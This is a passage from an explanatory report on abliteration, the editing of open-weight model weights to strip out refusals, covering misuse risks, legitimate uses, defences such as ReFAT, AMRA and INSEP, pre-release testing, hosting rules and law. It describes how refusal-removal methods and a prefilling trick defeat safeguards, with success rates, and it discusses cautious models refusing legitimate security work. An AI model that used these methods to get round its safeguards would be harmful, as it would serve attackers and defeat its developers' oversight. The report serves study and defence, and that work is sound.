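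Abliteration cannot give a weak model skills it never had, and 10a Labs found that 41% of uncensored models on Hugging Face have only 3 to 8 billion parameters. But refusal may be the only thing stopping a capable model from doing the task, and Carleo's team ran even the largest of their models on an ordinary laptop. The task was fairly easy, since the researchers supplied the program and named the flaw. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in somebody else's system would be much harder.

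Biology also requires practical skills that text may not provide. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether language models helped beginners with laboratory work. On the main measure, 5.2% of participants with access to the models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. The trial therefore found no benefit on that measure, but so few people succeeded in either group that it could easily have missed a modest one. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer models might help more.

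### Do the results apply to current models?

All of these experiments used models that are now old or small. Isaac and Gervais tested no model larger than 3 billion parameters, and Qwen has since replaced the generation of models that Carleo used. The results support the distinction between willingness and ability, but they do not show how much an abliterated version of a leading open-weight model could do in late 2026.

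The *International AI Safety Report*, as cited by WXXI News, estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a skill that appears in a leading closed model will probably be available in an open-weight model within about a year. Abliteration.ai's one-month turnaround suggests that removing the refusals need not add much to the delay.

The lag may still help defenders. Some security researchers told NPR that companies can use the most advanced closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have open-weight models of similar ability. This works only if the companies act in time, and attackers can still exploit an old flaw on systems that lack the repair. In other areas, such as fraud, there may be nothing to repair, so the lag helps less.

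An average lag is also a poor guide to any single task. In *Malla*, OpenAI's hosted models Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 were better at producing malicious code and phishing messages than two uncensored open-weight models. That comparison dates from January 2024 and is weak evidence about today's models, but it shows why a criminal may prefer a more capable hosted model even when an uncensored one is available.

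### Encouragement of vulnerable users

A model can do harm without giving the user any dangerous information. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that he worries more about how chatbots encourage people than about the instructions they provide. He described abliterated models that responded to plans for violence with cheerful approval, and he feared the effect on someone with no other social contact.

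Hunter was describing replies he had seen from the models, and NPR's report gives no measurements of how often this happens or how users respond. Chatbots with safeguards intact carry a similar risk, since some parents have accused them of encouraging their children to harm themselves. Abliteration could increase that risk by removing replies that decline to help or direct the user elsewhere.

Some developers present uncensored models as suitable for sensitive conversations. Lin and colleagues found 237 whose descriptions mentioned self-harm or mental health and 390 whose descriptions mentioned medical advice or anatomy. Some of these models may be intended to support people, and a keyword in a description does not show that a model encourages self-harm.

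False information is another danger for people who rely on a model for advice. Kabir and Tiganj found that their abliterated models stayed closer to the originals in how much they made up than those trained by reinforcement learning, which invented details about things that do not exist. The effect of abliteration varied more from model to model.

### Risks to privacy

An uncensored model may help its user invade someone else's privacy. In Lin's tests, uncensored models complied with 76.2% of requests involving privacy violations, compared with 32.1% for models with safeguards.

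A model may also reveal personal details memorised from its training data, but that risk comes mainly from access to the weights and seldom depends on abliteration.

A local model normally keeps conversations on the user's computer, which is a good reason to use one for medical or legal documents. This privacy depends on how the user sets up the model. The survey of publicly reachable services found that many disclosed details about their models and systems.

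### Legitimate uses

People who defend computer systems often need help with tasks that resemble an attacker's. They may have to respond to a break-in by working out what malicious code does, or judge whether an attacker could exploit a newly reported flaw. A model may refuse to help because it cannot verify that the user is authorised to do this work.

Such refusals can also be hard to predict. In Carleo's experiment, the unedited 7-billion-parameter model refused most requests involving longer programs but few involving shorter ones, although the researchers wanted the same flaw in each. A team that tried only short examples could conclude that refusals were rare and then find the model unusable on real software.

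The programs in that experiment are meant for defensive use. Developers train software to detect security flaws by showing it examples of safe and unsafe code, but Carleo and colleagues cite evidence that between 20% and 71% of the labels in some existing collections are wrong. If a model adds a known flaw to a safe program, developers can check for that flaw and discard the program if it is missing. The researchers chose not to publish their abliterated models or the vulnerable programs.

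Removing refusals also helps researchers measure what a model can do. Isaac and Gervais point out that a low score on a security test may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it refused the task. An evaluator who sees only the score may underestimate a dangerous ability, as would have happened with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Moderators need examples of harmful text to train and test their filters, and an uncensored model can generate them so that no one has to collect them from victims or extremist forums. Lin and colleagues turned the replies from their tests into a benchmark for this kind of research. Hunter told NPR that police could use modified models to simulate possible terrorist attacks, and Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, also thinks the models could help catch criminals.

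Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, regards language models as tools, like search engines, and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. He also fears that unrestricted models will entrench existing power if only powerful people can use them. His argument is strongest for lawful requests that a cautious model refuses, such as adult fiction or questions about drugs, and weaker for requests that would help someone injure other people, because the victims have no say in the user's choice.

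Some legitimate users don't need a model with all its refusals removed. Someone who mainly wants privacy can run an unedited model locally. For defensive security, training a model on the task may work better than abliteration. When Isaac and Gervais trained their small models on authorised security work, the average score on defensive tasks rose to 0.87, while compliance with harmful requests was 0.13, close to the original 0.10. SC Media reports that some cybersecurity firms already prefer to fine-tune existing models, while others find uncensored ones useful for advanced testing.

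## Can the removal of refusals be prevented, or its harm limited?

No published method reliably stops someone who has a model's weights from removing its refusals. Some methods make removal harder, and a model that never learned dangerous material can reveal less once it stops refusing. Hosting rules and laws are meant to limit who distributes or misuses an edited model.

### Are newer models harder to edit?

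Weidmann, who developed Heretic and Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, believes that removing a direction increasingly fails on newer models. If he is right, safety training may be getting harder to undo. Young tested Weidmann's claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* on five pairs of releases, with 9 to 23 months between the two releases in each pair.

For each model and method, Heretic made 100 trial edits. From those with a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1, Young kept the one with the fewest refusals. He then gave the edited model 972 harmful requests not used in the search, and the WildGuard classifier judged the replies. The direction-based methods included ordinary difference-in-means and a version of Piras's method that removes several directions.

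The middle columns of the next table show how many percentage points more often the newer model refused after the edit. The last two columns show the lowest refusal rate that any method reached.

| Older and newer model | Change, direction-based methods | Change, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation | Lowest rate, older | Lowest rate, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9% | 14.0% |
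| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7% | 18.0% |

Weidmann's account fits the OLMo pair best. Direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer model than in the older one, while Arbitrary-Rank Ablation worked about equally well on both. In the larger Qwen pair, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation became less effective on the newer model, and its decline was greater than that of the direction-based methods. In the Mistral pair, results were almost the same for both models.

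Someone who wants a compliant model can try every method and keep the best result, so the last two columns are a better guide to the risk. After the most effective edit, three of the newer models kept 7 to 13 points more refusals than their predecessors, but Gemma 4 kept far fewer. Even Qwen3.5 4B, the most resistant, refused only 18.0% of requests, down from 88.5%. Other people had already published versions of Qwen3.8 27B and Olmo 3.1 32B that refused 1.4% and 0.7% of requests. These versions averaged within a point of the originals on ability tests, although their probabilities on ordinary replies differed more from the originals' than those of Young's edited models did.

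Young found no uniform trend, and much of the variation between pairs could be noise. Heretic's search is partly random, and when Young repeated it on the two small Qwen models with a different random seed, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point increase after Arbitrary-Rank Ablation disappeared. Young ran each search on the eight larger models only once. Young allowed for this variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase with direction-based methods stood out under both.

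The choice of requests also mattered. After direction-based edits, Gemma 4's refusal rate was 49.3 percentage points higher than Gemma 2's on 200 malicious-code requests that Young had compiled, but 6.8 points lower on 772 requests from public benchmarks. A newer model may also refuse more often only until it is edited. Unedited Mistral Small 3.2 had a refusal rate 17.9 points higher than its predecessor's, but the edit eliminated this advantage.

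A change in a model's design can accidentally protect its refusals. All four Gemma and OLMo models in the study rescale each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can bring back a component that the edit removed. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the edit left (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $r = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the model then doubles the second number, the vector becomes (0.8, −1.2), which has a component of −0.48 along $r$. Young tried an edit that corrects for this rescaling. It reduced refusals in all four models but also lowered Gemma 4 31B's scores on five ability tests by an average of 21.4 points.

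The two models in each pair differ in size, design and training data, so the study cannot show whether safety training caused any of the differences. Nobody has checked WildGuard's judgements of edited models against human judgements. The models also answered with reasoning switched off, and reasoning can affect whether they refuse.

Newer models are not immune, though. According to an alert from the law firm Akerman, Weidmann told the *Financial Times* that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4, then Google's newest open-weight model. Young likewise found that Weidmann's method cut the refusal rate of Gemma 4 31B from 89.3% to 0.6%.

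### Training refusal to survive the edit

Developers can make refusals harder to remove by simulating the attack during training. In refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), Yu and colleagues remove the refusal direction from a model's activations while fine-tuning it to refuse harmful requests, so the model has to learn a way of refusing that does not depend on that direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that this cut the success rate of direction-removal attacks on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. A related method by Xie and colleagues, which removes the direction at random moments during training, reduced attack success by about 95%.

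The weakness of this approach is that it trains the model against a particular estimate of the refusal direction. An attacker can calculate a new one from the defended model, using different requests, another layer or another token position. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with ReFAT and then abliterated it, choosing the layer that worked best for the attacker. A classifier scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how far they complied with harmful requests. The defended model scored 0.73, only slightly below the undefended model's 0.80.

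Brugere and colleagues used ReFAT's published default settings, and more careful tuning might have helped. When they searched for better settings for several defences, some overall scores rose by up to 0.32. But a defence tuned against known attacks may not work against unknown ones.

Abu Shairah and colleagues take a different approach, called extended refusal. An ordinary refusal opens with words such as "I cannot", so the activations just before the reply carry a strong signal that a refusal is coming. Extended refusal trains models to discuss the request and explain what is wrong with it before declining, which spreads the signal over many tokens. Abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% in models without this training, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*.

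This is a large improvement against the standard attack, which is the kind the defence has faced, as Brugere and colleagues note. An editor who knew about the defence could record activations later in the reply, where the model turns from explaining to declining, and calculate a direction from those. The published figures do not show whether extended refusal would withstand this approach.

### Hiding the refusal direction

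Several defences try to spoil the subtraction that abliteration uses to find the refusal direction.

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, proposes a defence called AMRA. A block that would normally add the refusal signal to the residual stream instead adds a small random vector, called an alias. AMRA also corrects the matrices that later read from the stream, so that they respond to the alias as they would have responded to the original signal. The model should still refuse, but the usual subtraction should no longer reveal the direction responsible. Like abliteration, AMRA edits the weights directly, without training.

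Truong abliterated each model with and without the defence, and measured refusal on a scale where higher numbers mean stronger refusal.

| Model | Before abliteration, undefended | After abliteration, undefended | After abliteration, with AMRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.03 | 5.69 | 7.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.12 | −16.01 | −1.31 |

The Llama result is weak evidence because the undefended model's score was still clearly positive after the attack, which suggests the attack was not very effective. In Gemma, the defence made a much bigger difference, but the score was still negative and the attack partly succeeded. The defence also reduced Gemma's GSM8K score from 56.2% to 33.6%, a large loss for a developer to accept. Llama's GSM8K score fell by only 1.4 points.

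Truong points out that the method is useful only if developers apply it before a model's first release. If the unprotected weights are already public, an attacker can edit those instead. The same applies to any defence added after release, so none of this research makes existing open-weight models safer.

A developer can also mislead the editor by adding a decoy signal. Muhamed and colleagues built a strong decoy into a model's feed-forward blocks, so that the editor's subtraction identifies the decoy and the editor deletes it, leaving the real refusal mechanism in place. This reduced Heretic's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*. In another decoy defence, the developer accepts that refusals will be removed and trains the model to answer most hazardous requests with false information. That could frustrate someone who wants to build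 a weapon, but it would also mislead a safety researcher who removed the refusals to find out what the model knows.

INSEP, the method developed by Brugere and colleagues, makes harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction. Let $p$ be how far an activation extends along that direction. They measure the separation between the two groups as

$$d = \frac{(\text{mean } p_{\text{harmful}} - \text{mean } p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\text{variance of } p_{\text{harmful}} + \text{variance of } p_{\text{harmless}}}$$

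Suppose the two means are 10 and 2 and each variance is 4. The separation is 64/8, or 8. If training moves the means to 6 and 5 without changing the variances, the separation falls to 1/8. Deleting the direction would then remove very little of what distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, so most of the refusal mechanism should survive.

A model could also reach a low separation by losing its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, and it would then stop refusing altogether. To prevent this, the training rewards the model for giving the same refusals and ordinary answers as the original. Each step focuses on the requests that are still easiest to separate. The procedure also trains the model to refuse when someone has already started its reply with a phrase like "I'm happy to help with that", a common trick for making a model continue.

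### How well do the defences hold up?

Developers usually test their defences against only one or two attacks, which makes the results hard to compare. Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six other defences against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The next table shows harm scores for Qwen2.5 7B under three of the attacks. ART is another method that trains a model to keep refusing after the refusal direction is removed, and representation rerouting disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful answers.

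The last column shows whether the model still works. It gives the lowest of three scores: the share of replies that were coherent, the share that addressed the question, and the share of harmless requests the model did not refuse.

| Defence | Harm, removing one direction | Harm, removing several | Harm, Heretic | Lowest quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
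| ART | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 |

AMRA would rank first among the defences if only harm were measured, but its harm scores are the lowest only because it damaged the model. Nearly half of the model's replies were incoherent or did not answer the question. When one user asked how to make a realistic replica of a document for a prank, the model began numbering imaginary documents in a mixture of languages.

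ART worked well against the removal of one direction but much less well against Heretic's automated search. Representation rerouting made no real difference to any of the three attacks, which is less surprising because it was not designed to resist abliteration.

INSEP had the best overall score on all eight models when harm was averaged across the attacks. On Mistral 7B it only narrowly beat ART, 0.629 to 0.614, and it lost that lead when only the most successful attack on each model was counted. Brugere and colleagues developed INSEP and also designed the comparison. Their attackers mostly used requests that overlapped with INSEP's training data, although the defence also held when an attacker used an unrelated set.

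They did not test fine-tuning, or an attack that finds a new direction by optimising against the defended model, as Wollschläger's method could. They have not released any defended models, so other researchers cannot attack those models directly.

Tamper-resistant training defends against fine-tuning by simulating an attacker's training runs and adjusting the model so that those runs fail to restore harmful behaviour. Abliteration can get around this because it involves no training. In tests cited in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, an attacker tried 96 single-layer edits to Llama 3.1 8B and kept the most effective one. The attack still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on models defended against fine-tuning, compared with 99% on the undefended model.

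Repeated attempts favour the attacker. If each of 96 edits had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. Edits to the same model aren't independent, but an attacker can also switch to an entirely different method, while the developer cannot change the model's defence after release.

Arbitrary-Rank Ablation is a particular problem for defences that hide the refusal direction, because it works without identifying that direction. It adjusts the weights until a block's outputs on harmful requests resemble its outputs on harmless ones. Young recommends testing these defences against methods of this kind. Until that is done, the safest assumption is that a defence that withstands one edit may fail against another.

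### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering tries to stop a model from learning dangerous material in the first place.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. The models showed much less knowledge of the filtered subject, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated ones. The gap remained after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas training on about a hundred examples can remove refusals. Abliteration should be even less effective than further training against a filtered model, because it supplies no new text.

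O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. Someone who runs a filtered model locally could connect it to a search engine or give it scientific papers, so filtering protects best against users who cannot find the right sources themselves. The models were small by current standards, and a larger one might work out some of the missing material from general science.

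Filtering suits subjects in which the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most users never need it. It is much harder to apply to computer security, because people use the same knowledge of software flaws to attack systems and to repair them. Fraud, harassment and encouragement of self-harm require only fluent writing, not specialised knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by WXXI News, warns that features useful in medicine or research can also serve harmful purposes.

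Developers can also build safety into pre-training by changing how the data presents harmful subjects. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a study in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted abliteration better when trained with a full recipe of this kind than with partial ones. Both approaches require the developer to act before the most expensive part of training, so neither can repair a finished model.

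### Testing an altered model before release

If users will probably remove a model's refusals, its developer should find out before release what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a well-equipped attacker would and trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For computer security, they trained it to solve hacking challenges.

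The altered model did less well than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it was at most slightly more capable in biology and did not advance the state of the art overall. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to release the weights.

This is a stricter test than abliteration because the extra training can add skills as well as remove refusals. It still measures only what OpenAI's team could achieve in 2025. People who downloaded the model can combine it with better tools and training methods as these appear, and OpenAI cannot recall the files if its estimate was too low. Comparing a new model with existing ones could also miss a large risk that builds up over a series of releases, each adding only a little.

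*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center on terrorist misuse of AI, calls for developers to test how well a model resists abliteration before they release it openly. It also says that safeguards can probably be removed from every open-weight model. If so, such a test could show how much effort removal takes, but passing it would not make the model safe to release. OpenAI's approach addresses the more important issue of what happens after the safeguards are removed.

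A resistance test can easily mislead if it uses only one method. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the difference-in-means edit did not reduce refusals in Gemma 4 31B, which refused 89.3% of requests before the edit and 90.1% after it. That result alone would suggest the model was highly resistant, but Arbitrary-Rank Ablation removed nearly all of its refusals. Young therefore recommends using at least two kinds of edit, repeating each search with a different random seed, taking requests from several sources and having people check some of the automatic judgements.

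### Hosting sites and licences

Most people who use an uncensored model download one that somebody else has edited. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could make this harder by removing such models or restricting who can download them. According to WXXI News, the *International AI Safety Report* says that these sites can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. Most abliterated models fit that description less well than a model trained to write scam messages does, because their editors removed refusals in general and often describe the models as research tools.

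Young's study produced 46 edited models for release, but Young withheld the five based on Gemma 2 27B because Google's terms for that model forbid attempts to get around its safety filters. The Qwen models, the OLMo models, Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.2 are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to share altered versions. To download any of the five edited OLMo 2 models, people must log in to Hugging Face and share their contact details. Approval is automatic, so this records who downloaded the model but doesn't prevent anyone from getting it.

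Withholding the Gemma models had little effect because other people had already uploaded abliterated versions of Gemma 2 27B to Hugging Face. A licence gives the developer grounds to complain but does not stop a program from running.

Removing an uncensored model from a hosting site does not delete the copies people have already made, and anyone can quickly make another. Young's direction-based searches on models with 22 to 32 billion parameters took a median of 18 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, and the searches for Arbitrary-Rank Ablation took 81 minutes. Akerman reports that a *Financial Times* journalist with no specialist hardware used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. WXXI News reports that Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available in case sites take abliterated models down.

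Hosting rules can still deter casual users. Someone who finds a ready-made model through a search may not want to install an editing tool, even an easy one. A site could also stop recommending uncensored models or displaying their download counts. These measures would inconvenience legitimate users too, and do almost nothing to stop a determined criminal.

### Checks on customers of hosted services

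A company that runs an uncensored model for its customers keeps the usual controls of a hosted service and can also verify their identities. These measures matter most for the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run them at home, while a customer who loses access to a small model can download it.

Abliteration.ai shows how much depends on the company's own choices. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026) describes the company as openly proud of building AI that "doesn't say no". Customers set their own rules, so the moderation layer that SC Media describes would not stop a customer who wants no limits.

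Wright (2026) reports in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* that the company launched the cheaper version in October 2026. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about seven in ten websites, and site owners were rushing to install the fixes. A model that doesn't refuse to work on such flaws could help owners test their systems, or help an attacker break in before the fixes are installed. Wright considers the timing the worst possible. The company could temporarily restrict requests about the new flaws in such an emergency, but this is impossible when a model runs on the attacker's own computer.

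*Guardrails Under Test* proposes legal obligations for companies throughout a model's supply chain, including those that run it for others. This would close one gap in the current rules, which mostly apply to the developer that trained the model.

### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as documenting the models' training. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who alters a model also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a change that uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

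Abliteration comes nowhere near that threshold. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a third of the pre-training comes to roughly 385,000 processor-hours. At 18 minutes per search, an editor could repeat Young's direction-based procedure more than a million times before using as much. (The processors were not identical, but the difference is far too small to matter.)

A person who abliterates a model therefore does not normally become a provider under this test. But the threshold is only indicative, and what matters is whether the model has changed significantly. A regulator could argue that removing the refusals of a very capable model greatly increases its systemic risk, even if the edit used little computing power. That argument seems reasonable, but it goes against the measure the Commission chose, and someone who had edited a model could fairly say there was no warning of it in the guidelines.

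The law can impose duties on a model's original developer even if it imposes none on the person who edits the model. The AI Act relaxes some requirements for open-source models, but not for those that pose systemic risk. Providers of those models must assess and reduce that risk, and a serious assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what happens when users remove its safeguards.

In the United States, no general federal law requires a language model to refuse harmful requests or forbids anyone to remove its refusals. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. The act applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Someone who edits a finished model for a few dollars uses far less computing than this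 threshold or the European one.

Both sets of rules use computing power to identify who needs regulating. This works for training, where computing power and cost tend to rise with a model's ability, but it works badly for abliteration, which can change how a model behaves while using almost no computing power.

Ordinary criminal law still applies to people who use a model to commit fraud or break into computers. US law also makes it a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that somebody use the information for a violent federal crime. Publishing a general-purpose abliterated model would rarely meet that standard, because prosecutors would have to prove that intent. Courts can use these laws to punish a user after the harm, if investigators find out who was responsible, but cannot use them to remove a dangerous file from circulation.

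### Should people have access to unrestricted models?

Weidmann opposes restrictions mainly because of who would control them. He told NPR that leaving the decision to a few companies creates "a stifling intellectual climate". Those companies can use versions of their own models without the restrictions that apply to the public, and he expects this advantage to become permanent if nobody else has such access.

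Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, emphasises the danger to other people. He compares abliterated models to sociopaths, since such a model can have considerable ability and nothing that makes it hold back. His concern is more serious because developers cannot withdraw a dangerous model once they have released it, whereas they can later relax restrictions that prove too cautious.

According to WXXI News, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends testing before release and discusses restrictions on access, but acknowledges that the available measures have flaws. Once weights are public, it is hard to tell legitimate users from malicious ones. A rule strict enough to stop most criminals would also stop many of the security workers, researchers and writers who have good reasons to use an unrestricted model.

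The disagreement is partly about how much harm these models add. Weidmann's comparison with search engines is most convincing for information anyone can already find, and for small models with limited skills. It is less convincing as models learn to carry out tasks, because a search engine can point to an article about a software flaw but cannot write and test the code that exploits it. Yoon's warning is a prediction, and researchers have so far documented little serious harm from abliterated models.

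Restrictions on today's small models would probably achieve little, since the files and the tools for editing them have already spread. The decision whether to publish the weights of a much more capable model can still make a difference. Weidmann's worry about concentrated power and Yoon's worry about misuse both apply most strongly to such a model. A developer can reduce the conflict between these two worries by filtering out the most dangerous specialised knowledge and testing the model without its refusals. If the test still shows a serious danger, the developer has to choose which worry to put first, because it can't control how people use the weights once it publishes them.
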